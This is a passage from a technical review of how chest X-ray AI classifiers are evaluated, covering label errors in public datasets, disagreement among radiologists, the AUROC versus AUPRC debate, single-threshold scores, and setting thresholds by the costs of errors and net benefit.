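| Prevalence | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True precision | Measured precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 90% | 86% | 92% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 41% | 31% | 26% |

At 1% prevalence, a reader of the results would conclude that the tool misses most cases, when it actually finds nine in ten.

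### How often the public labels are wrong

The developers of ChestX-ray14 expected their labels to be more than 90% accurate. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, checked this on 50 positive images for each label. One radiologist judged the images by a lenient rule that accepted any image that could plausibly show the finding, and by a stricter rule closer to clinical practice. The table gives the share of positive labels that were correct. The developers' own figures come from a different dataset.

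| Label | Developers' figure | Lenient rule | Clinical rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Consolidation | – | 80% | 66% |
| Nodule | 96% | 76% | 64% |
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Edema | – | 76% | 40% |
| Emphysema | – | 14% | 10% |

Emphysema is a lung disease, but 86% of the images with that label showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin, because the labelling software matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. The pneumothorax figure overstates the labels' accuracy, because the many images with chest drains often showed no remaining air around the lung. Researchers still have to work around these errors, so *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main test on a separate set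 of images in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

Labels that software extracts from radiology reports can be very reliable when they only classify a radiograph as normal or abnormal. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, such labels for ChestX-ray14 images agreed with three radiologists 97% of the time. Labels are less reliable when they have to name the abnormality.

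More recent checks of the other two datasets found that their labels were no more accurate. Rafferty and colleagues asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The ranges below show how often the radiologists agreed with the label.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---:|---:|
| No finding | 80–85% | 75–85% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80–95% | 50–65% |
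| Pleural effusion | 55–70% | 65–70% |
| Pneumonia | 40–45% | 15–35% |
| Pneumothorax | 30–40% | 20–40% |
| Lung lesion | 15–30% | 30–40% |

Each figure comes from only 20 images, so an agreement of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. The study also judged the lung lesion labels strictly, because it took them to mean lung cancer. Still, agreement was low for pneumothorax in both datasets and for both radiologists. In most of the disputed cases, the original report supported the radiologist rather than the label (61 of 71 images from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert), which suggests that the labelling software misread the text.

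Labels can also miss findings that were left out of the radiology reports, and a check of mostly positive labels can't reveal these omissions. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026) compared expert readings with the labels of 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies. The experts found 1,080 enlarged hearts, but the dataset labelled only 14 of them as cardiomegaly. In 95% of the missed cases, the report neither mentioned nor ruled out an enlarged heart. A perfect cardiomegaly detector scored against these labels would have a precision of 1.3%.

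That figure comes from a sample unlike MIMIC-CXR as a whole. Of the 2,160 studies, 1,998 carried the "no finding" label, compared with about a third of the full dataset. The researchers also selected equal numbers of enlarged and normal hearts. The study is therefore more useful for explaining why labels go missing than for estimating how often this happens.

Better text extraction can only partly close the gap between labels taken from reports and what radiologists see on the image. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) describes a model trained to predict from a report what radiologists would see on the image. Its labels matched the image better than those of radiologists who had labelled the reports, by 0.12 to 0.21 in F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 1). Reports evidently contain clues to findings they don't state, but labels predicted from those clues are still guesses about the image.

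### When expert readers disagree

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (July 2026), Fytas, Selby and colleagues tested how much the source of the labels matters. Two consultant radiologists at Cambridge University Hospitals labelled 650 radiographs without seeing the reports or any patient history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the 650 reports without seeing the images. The team then scored 34 classifiers against each set of labels.

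Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version used here counts a disagreement between "positive" and "negative" more heavily than one involving "uncertain".

| Finding | Two readers of the images | Two readers of the reports | Settled image labels and report labels |
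|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |

The consultants agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation, yet those labels matched the images poorly. Fytas and colleagues attribute many of these mismatches to missing context. A white patch is easy to call an opacity, but deciding whether it is consolidation often takes knowledge of the patient, which whoever wrote the report had but the image readers lacked.

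Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were missing from the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were missing from the image labels. The classifiers' average AUROC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. The best classifier for consolidation on image labels ranked 13th on report labels, and the best one for atelectasis on report labels ranked ninth on image labels. The ranking for effusion barely changed.

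The two image readers differed most on cardiomegaly. One marked it on 153 of the 650 radiographs (23.5%) and the other on 21 (3.2%). The settled labels also contain 21 cases, and their "uncertain" and "negative" counts match the second reader's exactly, which suggests that the senior radiologist sided with that reader throughout. The reports mentioned an enlarged heart in 17 to 19 cases.

A classifier that agreed with the first reader on every radiograph would flag 153 hearts as enlarged. At most 21 of those would be correct according to the second reader, a precision of 14% or less. A classifier that always agreed with the second reader would have a sensitivity of at most 14% when scored against the first. Yet each classifier would match one experienced radiologist perfectly. Differences like this could partly explain why AZchest and ChestEye had contrasting results on enlarged hearts.

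The team repeated the exercise on 735 MIMIC-CXR radiographs. The image readers marked 27 and 9 enlarged hearts, while the "Findings" sections of the reports described 188 and the "Impression" sections 101. The reports contained far more cardiomegaly than the readers saw, the reverse of what Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues found in the same dataset. Their sample came mostly from reports with nothing abnormal, which explains much of the conflict. Reading habits may also contribute, because the heart looks larger on portable AP films and some radiologists are reluctant to call it enlarged on them, whereas Agudelo-Londoño's group used only PA films.

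Fytas and colleagues don't recommend either source of labels over the other. They argue that image labels suit a test of what software can detect on the film, and that report labels suit a test of whether its output matches the interpretation that guided care. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the cardiomegaly problem, because both readers labelled the same images under the same instructions.

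### The same alarms against CT and against visible findings

CT can settle some of these disputes, but researchers must then decide which CT findings should count. Kim's group studied 5,887 people who had a radiograph and a CT within a month of each other at three Korean health-screening centres. They counted any abnormality that needed further investigation or treatment as a case. Three radiologists then reviewed the radiographs of everyone with such an abnormality and voted on which abnormalities were visible and which were clearly visible. The counts of alarms and misses below are calculated from the published percentages.

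| What counted as a case | Cases | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any such abnormality on CT | 618 | 431 | 1,390 | 187 | 69.7% | 73.6% | 23.7% |
| Also visible on the radiograph | 405 | 335 | 1,486 | 70 | 82.7% | 72.9% | 18.4% |
| Also clearly visible | 227 | 204 | 1,617 | 23 | 89.9% | 71.4% | 11.2% |

The software raised 1,821 alarms in every row. The stricter rules removed many of the cases it had missed, so sensitivity rose. They also removed cases it had found, and more than half of its correct alarms became false ones. Specificity barely changed because normal radiographs dominate it. (The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity of 83.3% for clearly visible cases, but that figure doesn't fit the same 1,821 alarms and probably reflects a different threshold.)

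Sensitivity and precision are comparable only if they come from the same row. A manufacturer could make this tool look good by quoting sensitivity from the bottom row and precision from the top one. The top row is the relevant one for a doctor who wants to know whether a negative result rules out disease, because it includes tumours that are not visible on the X-ray. The lower rows are a fairer measure of how well the software reads radiographs.

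These results cover all abnormalities together. Most people with an abnormality had a type that this version of the software wasn't built to detect, which lowers its sensitivity in every row. The sample included just one pneumothorax, so the size of the effect for that finding is unknown.

### Do label errors average out in large datasets?

The common defence of noisy labels, that errors cancel out across hundreds of thousands of images, is partly true for training. If errors occur at random, a network with enough data learns a score of b + (a − b) × the true probability of the finding, where a is the fraction of images with the finding that are labelled positive and b is the fraction of images without it that are labelled positive. With the error rates used earlier, an image that definitely shows a pneumothorax would score 0.80 and a definitely normal one 0.01. These scores are wrong as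 probabilities, but they still rank the radiographs in the right order.

This defence does not hold for testing. A test on 1,000,000 radiographs at 1% prevalence would include 10,000 real cases and 9,900 false ones, so the perfect classifier would still have a measured sensitivity of 50%. The larger sample narrows the margin of error to less than one percentage point either way but does not correct the estimate. Evaluators could correct for random errors with the formulas above, but experts would first need to check a sample of both positive and negative labels to estimate a and b.

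Many of the labelling errors are systematic. A network trained on the emphysema labels in ChestX-ray14 would learn to detect air under the skin, and more images with the same mistake would reinforce the error. Similarly, if reports omit long-standing cardiomegaly, a network trained on them may learn which enlarged hearts radiologists mention.

If the test labels come from the same source, such errors don't show up in the score. A network that reproduced all 99 false pneumothorax labels along with the 100 true ones would have a measured sensitivity and precision of 100%, even though nearly half of its alarms would be wrong. Oakden-Rayner warned of this kind of undetected failure and recommended a separate test set that experts have labelled by looking at the images.

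Testing a network against expert labels reveals the problem but doesn't improve the network. Agudelo-Londoño's group trained a network on their expert labels for cardiomegaly, and it reached an AUROC of 0.85. They couldn't compare this with training on the original labels because only 16 studies in their sample were originally labelled positive for cardiomegaly.

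## Which summary scores are fair for comparing models when findings are rare?

When two classifiers are compared at one threshold each, often neither is clearly better, because one has higher sensitivity and the other has higher specificity. Researchers therefore also compare models across all thresholds using the area under a curve, usually AUROC or AUPRC. These two scores can rank the same models differently.

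### Drawing the two curves

Suppose a classifier scores ten radiographs, two of which show a pneumothorax. An evaluator sorts the radiographs from highest to lowest score, and the two with a pneumothorax rank second and sixth. The evaluator then lowers the threshold past one radiograph at a time and recalculates the classifier's results at each step.

| Last radiograph flagged | Pneumothorax? | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
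|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st | No | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 2nd | Yes | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3rd | No | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 4th | No | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5th | No | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 6th | Yes | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 10th | No | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity. Each row of the table gives one point on each curve.

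AUROC is the average sensitivity over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. It also equals the share of positive-negative pairs that the classifier ranks correctly, here 11 of 16, or 0.69. AUPRC is the average precision over all sensitivities. The usual estimate is the average of the precision at each positive radiograph, here (50% + 33%) / 2, or 0.42.

A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5 at any prevalence. Its precision is about equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so its AUPRC is also about equal to the prevalence. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the AUPRC of such a classifier as 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive.

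### Why AUPRC values for different findings don't compare

Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.27 for pleural effusion and 0.05 for pneumothorax with the MIMIC-CXR labels. An AUPRC of 0.30 would therefore be barely better than guessing for effusion but six times the random value for pneumothorax.

The same difficulty arises when one finding has a different prevalence in two test sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which average precision is 0.918 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.463 at 5%, although the ROC curve is the same. Rafferty and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on one public dataset, tested them on others, and reported marked drops in AUPRC and F1. After their filtering, pneumothorax made up 10.3% of the radiographs from CheXpert but 0.23% of those from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. A model's AUPRC for pneumothorax would be lower on PadChest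 than on CheXpert even if it ranked the radiographs equally well in both. The PadChest test set would also have contained only about five pneumothoraces, so chance would affect the score too.

No simple correction removes the effect of prevalence on AUPRC. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling the range between it and 1. All three adjusted scores still changed with prevalence, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of each model's curve. The lowest possible AUPRC also rises with prevalence. A model that ranked every negative above every positive would score about 0.03 at a prevalence of 5% and 0.31 at 50%. *SubROC* (2025), which describes a method for finding groups in which a model does unusually well or badly,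 links AUPRC's dependence on prevalence to this minimum.

A more elaborate alternative, the precision-recall-gain curve, rescales both axes to account for prevalence. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox, reports that the start of this curve is usually undefined when the highest-scoring example is a true positive, as it should be for a good model. This causes a problem for the original calculation of the area under the curve, so the toolbox also offers a partial area that leaves out the start.

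### The case against AUROC

Richardson and colleagues trace the criticism of AUROC to a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who argued that ROC curves can make a classifier look too good when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because a large rise in the number of false positives barely changes the false-positive rate. For a rare finding, the same rise can sharply reduce precision.

Saito and Rehmsmeier used simulations and small worked examples to argue that ROC plots can mislead readers who misinterpret specificity, whereas precision-recall plots directly show what fraction of positive results are right.

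They also simulated two models with the same AUROC but different strengths. Their score distributions give the following results at a prevalence of 2%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUPRC | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Precision at 20% sensitivity | 72% | 7% |
| Precision at 90% sensitivity | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| False-positive rate at 90% sensitivity | 66% | 44% |

Model A ranks some positives at the very top of the list, an advantage that AUROC does not reflect. But a hospital that wanted to find 90% of pneumothoraces would get fewer false alarms from Model B, despite its much lower AUPRC, though neither model would be good enough for that job.

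### What McDermott and colleagues proved

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim that AUPRC is the better score for rare outcomes. Their Theorem 1 writes both scores in terms of the false-positive rate, FPR. For each positive case, set the threshold t at that case's score and calculate the FPR. Then, with p as the prevalence and each average taken over the positive cases:

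AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [FPR(t) / flagging rate(t)]

The flagging rate is the share of all radiographs that score above the threshold. In the list of ten, the FPRs at the two pneumothoraces are 1/8 and 4/8. Their average is 5/16, so AUROC is 11/16, as before. AUPRC divides each FPR by the flagging rate, which is 2/10 at the first pneumothorax and 6/10 at the second, counting the pneumothorax at the threshold as flagged. This multiplies the first FPR by 5 and the second by about 1.7. False positives near the top of the list therefore count more in AUPRC, because few radiographs score that high.

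Theorem 2 concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a positive with the negative directly above it. The list of ten has two such pairs.

| Ranking | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, with pneumothoraces 2nd and 6th | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| After swapping 1st and 2nd | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| After swapping 5th and 6th | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each swap corrects one of the 16 pairs, so each raises AUROC by 1/16. The swap at the top raises AUPRC far more than the other does. By the theorem, this holds for any list, whether positives are rare or common.

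The choice between the scores therefore depends on which errors matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when the harm from each kind of error is unknown or when missed cases are especially harmful, as in early cancer screening. Screening uses low thresholds, so whether a patient is missed depends on errors among patients the model ranks lower. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

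Pneumothorax detection doesn't clearly belong to either category. A miss can be fatal, which by this reasoning favours AUROC, but current tools find most pneumothoraces and their main weakness is false alarms. Both scores can also be misleading here. Models A and B have the same AUROC, and A has a much higher AUPRC, but B performs better at the sensitivity a hospital would probably want.

### AUPRC and groups with different prevalence

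Theorem 3 applies the same reasoning to two groups of patients, assuming that the scores are perfectly calibrated in the group where the finding is rarer. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the swap that most increases AUPRC almost certainly involves two patients from the other group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC may therefore favour improvements for the group where the finding is more common.

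McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they repeatedly made whichever swap most raised the chosen summary score, AUROC or AUPRC. In a more realistic one, they randomly reshuffled the predicted scores 15 times at each step and kept the best result. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking mainly in the 5% group, and in the second experiment it made the ranking worse in the 1% group. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups about equally. The groups had only 100 or 200 members, so the 1% group would have contained about one or two positives.

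The results on real data were weaker. The researchers trained models on four tabular datasets and compared groups by sex and race. AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did where prevalence differed most, but results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905). None of the datasets contained images, so the size of the effect in chest X-ray models is unknown.

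*From Detection to Mitigation* measures bias in chest X-ray classifiers by the AUPRC gaps between racial groups. Those gaps may partly reflect differences in prevalence, so reducing them could mean changing a model to compensate for those differences.

### Replies and remaining disagreements

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that said AUPRC was preferable for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most commonly cited paper was by Davis and Goadrich, who discussed the curves rather than the areas under them. The difference matters because a reader can look up a particular sensitivity on a curve, whereas the area averages over all sensitivities.

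Richardson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating ratios of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:99, with 1,000 repetitions at each ratio. The median AUROC stayed constant while AUPRC changed sharply. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (Li, 2024) compared 18 scores across 156 data scenarios. AUROC varied least with prevalence, both in its values for individual models and in its rankings of them.

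These simulations keep case difficulty constant, but adding only easy negatives raises AUROC. For example, adding ten obviously normal radiographs to the bottom of the list of ten would raise AUROC from 0.69 to 0.86 and leave AUPRC at 0.42. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern in antibody data. A chest X-ray test set full of healthy outpatients can therefore give a higher AUROC than one from intensive care, even if the model is no better at telling a pneumothorax from a skin fold.

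For users who care mainly about the highest-ranked cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC that covers only low false-positive rates. Over false-positive rates from 0 to 10%, Model A has an average sensitivity of 45% and Model B 18%, at any prevalence. But a 10% limit is too high for rare chest findings. At a prevalence of 2%, a model with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of only 16%, so a limit nearer 1% would be more useful.

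Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to partial AUROC because a tolerable false-positive rate depends on prevalence and sensitivity. They also see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since it is meant to measure how well a model separates patients with and without a condition. They criticise AUPRC because it mixes that ability with prevalence and ignores true negatives. But they accept that AUROC is incomplete and that no particular AUROC value makes a model useful.

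Recent papers still disagree. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats that AUROC can be deceptive under severe imbalance and that the precision-recall curve is often more informative. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* describes a model for predicting which patients hospitalised with COVID-19 would need dialysis. The model had an AUROC of 0.928 but found only 37% of those patients. This is a good argument against reporting AUROC alone, but it doesn't show that the AUROC was inflated, because a lower threshold would have found more patients without changing the AUROC.

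*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both scores for tasks in which false alarms must stay below a fixed share of all alarms. It proposes a score based on the highest sensitivity a model can reach within that limit. This score is closer to what a radiology department needs to know, though it would still depend on local prevalence.

The dispute arises partly because AUROC and precision-recall curves measure different things. AUROC is better for checking whether a model ranks patients equally well in groups or hospitals with different prevalences, provided the cases are similarly difficult. Precision-recall curves are better for showing what fraction of alarms will be correct in a particular population. The evidence does not support a general rule that rare findings require AUPRC.

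### F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

Other common scores apply to a single threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a type of average that stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the tool's yes/no answers and the true ones, so it is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for random ones. For the tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the scores are:

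| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 92% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 48% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

F1 falls by two-thirds although the tool's error rates don't change, so F1 scores of 0.91 for effusion and 0.31 for pneumothorax can come from equally good detectors. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the tool's F1 is 0.31 for detecting pneumothorax and 0.99 for detecting its absence.

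Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, but a tool that scores 0.94 can still be wrong in 82% of its alarms. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness for this reason.

Supporters favor MCC because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* calls it the most robust choice for imbalanced data and cites an example with an accuracy of 0.90, an F1 of 0.95 and an MCC of −0.03. Those figures are possible only if about nine in ten cases are positive, whereas positives are rare for pneumothorax. When positives are rare, F1 and MCC fall together, as the table shows. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that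 MCC can be unstable when imbalance is extreme.

F1, balanced accuracy and MCC can also fall when a model's probabilities become more accurate. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated a model that had been underestimating the risk of ovarian cancer. This improved its probabilities but lowered all three scores at a fixed threshold of 10%. Recalibration had moved more women above the threshold, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Doctors might welcome that change, because missing a cancer is usually worse than operating too extensively on a benign tumour.

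### Averages that hide a useless output

Developers of multi-label classifiers often combine the results for all findings into one number. A macro average calculates the score for each finding separately and then takes the mean, so every finding counts equally. A micro average first adds up the true positives, false positives and misses across findings, so common findings dominate. Here is an invented test on 1,000 radiographs:

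| Finding | Cases | True positives | False positives | Missed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 250 | 225 | 25 | 25 | 95.0% | 0.90 |
| Atelectasis | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 96.0% | 0.90 |
| Cardiomegaly | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 96.0% | 0.90 |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 97.2% | 0.07 |

The model misses nine of the ten pneumothorax cases, and 19 of its 20 pneumothorax alarms are false. The micro-averaged F1 is still 0.88, because pneumothorax contributes only ten of the 660 positive labels. The macro-averaged F1 is 0.69, which is low enough to suggest a problem, but it would be 0.84 if the model classified 13 other findings well instead of three. The failure is not visible in macro-averaged accuracy, because pneumothorax has the highest accuracy of the four findings.

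Macro-averaged AUPRC also combines scores that have different baselines, so a low score for pneumothorax may reflect either a poor model or a rare finding. Readers can tell these apart only if a table lists the AUPRC and prevalence for each finding.

### What the guidance recommends

*Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives recommendations from an international consortium of 73 experts on image analysis. Users first describe their task in a "problem fingerprint", which covers properties such as class imbalance and the quality of the reference standard. A decision tree then leads them to suitable scores. The consortium recommends using several complementary scores, because one score rarely covers everything that matters.

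Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein (2025), in *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation*, report that organizers of a quarter of biomedical image analysis competitions from 2018 to 2022 justified their choice of score by its popularity, and organizers of more than half gave no justification. Three competitions had final rankings based on two scores that were mathematically identical but had different names.

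Van Calster and colleagues recommend a core set of measures and plots for models that predict medical outcomes: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps this list. F1 is the only one of the 32 measures it reviews that fails both of the paper's tests. The first test is whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and the second is whether the measure either reflects only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

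The guidance treats precision, NPV, sensitivity and specificity as optional additions. That is reasonable for a model that gives doctors a probability, but less so for chest X-ray software such as hChestXR, which gives only a yes or no for each finding.

A developer choosing between two networks can sensibly start by comparing their AUROCs for each finding on the same test set, and precision-recall curves can show which network does better at the required sensitivity. The area under either curve doesn't show how a network will perform at a given threshold. Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would leave them unchanged, but a tool with a threshold of 0.50 would then never raise an alarm. AZchest, for example, had an AUROC of 96.4% for tuberculosis, but only one alarm in 12 was correct at its operating point.

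## How should the threshold for each finding be set and moved to a new hospital?

A different threshold would have changed how many tuberculosis cases AZchest missed and how many false alarms it raised from the same scores. Any threshold implies a judgement about how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more true case, but most of the rules developers use leave that judgement unstated.

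### Four rules applied to one detector

The table shows how four common rules for setting the threshold of a hypothetical pneumothorax detector would perform on 10,000 radiographs from a hospital where 2% of radiographs (200 of the 10,000) show a pneumothorax. The detector's scores for radiographs with and without a pneumothorax follow two normal distributions of equal width, with means 2.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. The scores are assumed to be calibrated at this hospital.

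| Rule | Flags a probability above | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 76 | 25 | 124 | 75% |
| Costs of errors, with a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm | 5% | 162 | 506 | 38 | 24% |
| Youden's index | 2% | 179 | 1,035 | 21 | 15% |
| Target sensitivity of 95% | 0.8% | 190 | 1,923 | 10 | 9% |

A fixed threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the scores are calibrated and a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. For pneumothorax, this threshold would miss most cases. hChestXR also uses 0.50, yet it found 90% of visible pneumothoraces at the four hospitals that Basar and colleagues studied. Its 0.50 is probably a point on the software's own scale rather than a 50% chance that the finding is present. If the scores were calibrated for those patients, more than half of the alarms for each finding should have been correct,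 but only 43% were for nodules and for edema.

A target sensitivity is easy to explain to doctors. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, ran the same tuberculosis software at two thresholds, one chosen for high sensitivity and the other meant to resemble radiologists' performance. But a sensitivity target doesn't limit false alarms. In the table, moving the threshold from Youden's index to the 95% sensitivity target finds 11 more pneumothoraces and adds 888 false alarms.

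Checking the target also takes many labelled radiographs. A hospital would need about 5,000 to get 100 pneumothoraces at a prevalence of 2%, and 20,000 at 0.5%. If the tool found 95 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 89% to 98%.

### Why Youden's index floods a rare finding

Youden's index is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, and the rule picks the threshold that maximizes it. Lowering the threshold slightly flags an additional share of the positive radiographs and an additional share of the negative ones. The index rises as long as the first share is larger, so it peaks at the score that is equally common in both groups.

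A score exactly at the threshold set by Youden's index provides no evidence either way, so a radiograph with that score is as likely to show the finding as the prevalence alone would suggest. With calibrated scores, the index therefore flags every radiograph whose probability of the finding is above the prevalence. Its formula doesn't include prevalence, because it uses only the share of radiographs flagged among those with the finding and the share flagged among those without it. The index still treats one missed case as equal to (1 − p) / p false alarms, where p is the prevalence. That is four false alarms at a prevalence of 20%, 49 at 2% and 199 at 0.5%. A doctor might accept four for an effusion, but few would deliberately choose 199.

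*PulmoSight-XAI* follows the rule in current use, which picks the threshold for each finding with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity on a validation set. This threshold also has the highest Youden's index. Its developers tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.02. They report sensitivity and specificity on 9,452 frontal test images but not precision, which can be calculated from those figures and the number of cases of each finding.

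| Finding | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cardiomegaly | 33.3% | 90.6% | 85.3% | 75% |
| Pleural effusion | 32.8% | 84.1% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Fracture | 12.0% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 45% |
| Lung lesion | 12.0% | 75.9% | 83.5% | 38% |
| Pneumothorax | 8.4% | 80.8% | 90.7% | 44% |
| Pleural other | 5.3% | 65.2% | 92.4% | 33% |

Pneumothorax was far more common in this dataset than it is in most hospitals. With the same error rates, precision would be 15% at a prevalence of 2%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it would be about 4%, meaning one alarm in 24 would be correct.

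These thresholds are also sensitive to small changes in the software. Averaging each network's scores over five slightly altered copies of an image usually improved the ranking a little, but some results got worse. The developers attribute the worse results to scores shifting away from the thresholds they had tuned.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

The alternative is to state the costs first. Let r be the calibrated probability that a radiograph shows the finding, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and treat correct answers as free. Flagging the radiograph has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − r. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of r × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when r × C_FN is larger than (1 − r) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

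Flag when r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. With each false alarm counted as 1 and each miss as 19, the errors in the first table total 1,228 at the 5% threshold, compared with 1,434 for Youden's index, 2,113 for the sensitivity target and 2,381 for the fixed threshold of 0.5.

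Prevalence doesn't appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it. As a finding becomes rarer, fewer radiographs reach 5% and are flagged. Every flagged radiograph has at least a 5% probability of the finding, so precision is at least 5% and usually much higher.

Agreeing on the ratio is difficult. One way is to ask radiologists how many radiographs they would recheck to find one pneumothorax they would otherwise have missed. An answer of 20 means they would accept 19 false alarms for one true one, which gives a threshold of 5%. The answer should differ between findings and between uses. A false alarm matters little if it only moves a radiograph up the reading list, but much more if it leads to a CT scan.

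### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same trade-off to measure how useful a tool is. For n radiographs and a threshold probability t:

Net benefit = TP / n − FP / n × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) equals C_FP / C_FN, so the formula converts false positives into an equivalent number of true positives before subtracting them. A tool that never flags anything has a net benefit of 0, and a perfect tool has a net benefit equal to the prevalence.

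For the invented detector at a threshold of 5%, net benefit is 162/10,000 − 506/10,000 × 1/19, or 0.014. That is as good as finding about 135 of the 200 pneumothoraces with no false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, the detector raises 120 true alarms and 119 false ones, and each false alarm counts as a quarter of a true one, so net benefit is 0.009. The second figure isn't lower because 20% is a worse threshold. It is lower because false alarms count for more, so a fair comparison of thresholds has to keep the weight fixed:

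| Threshold | True alarms | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss is 19 times as bad | Net benefit if a miss is 4 times as bad |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% (Youden's index) | 179 | 1,035 | 0.012 | −0.008 |
| 5% | 162 | 506 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 120 | 119 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

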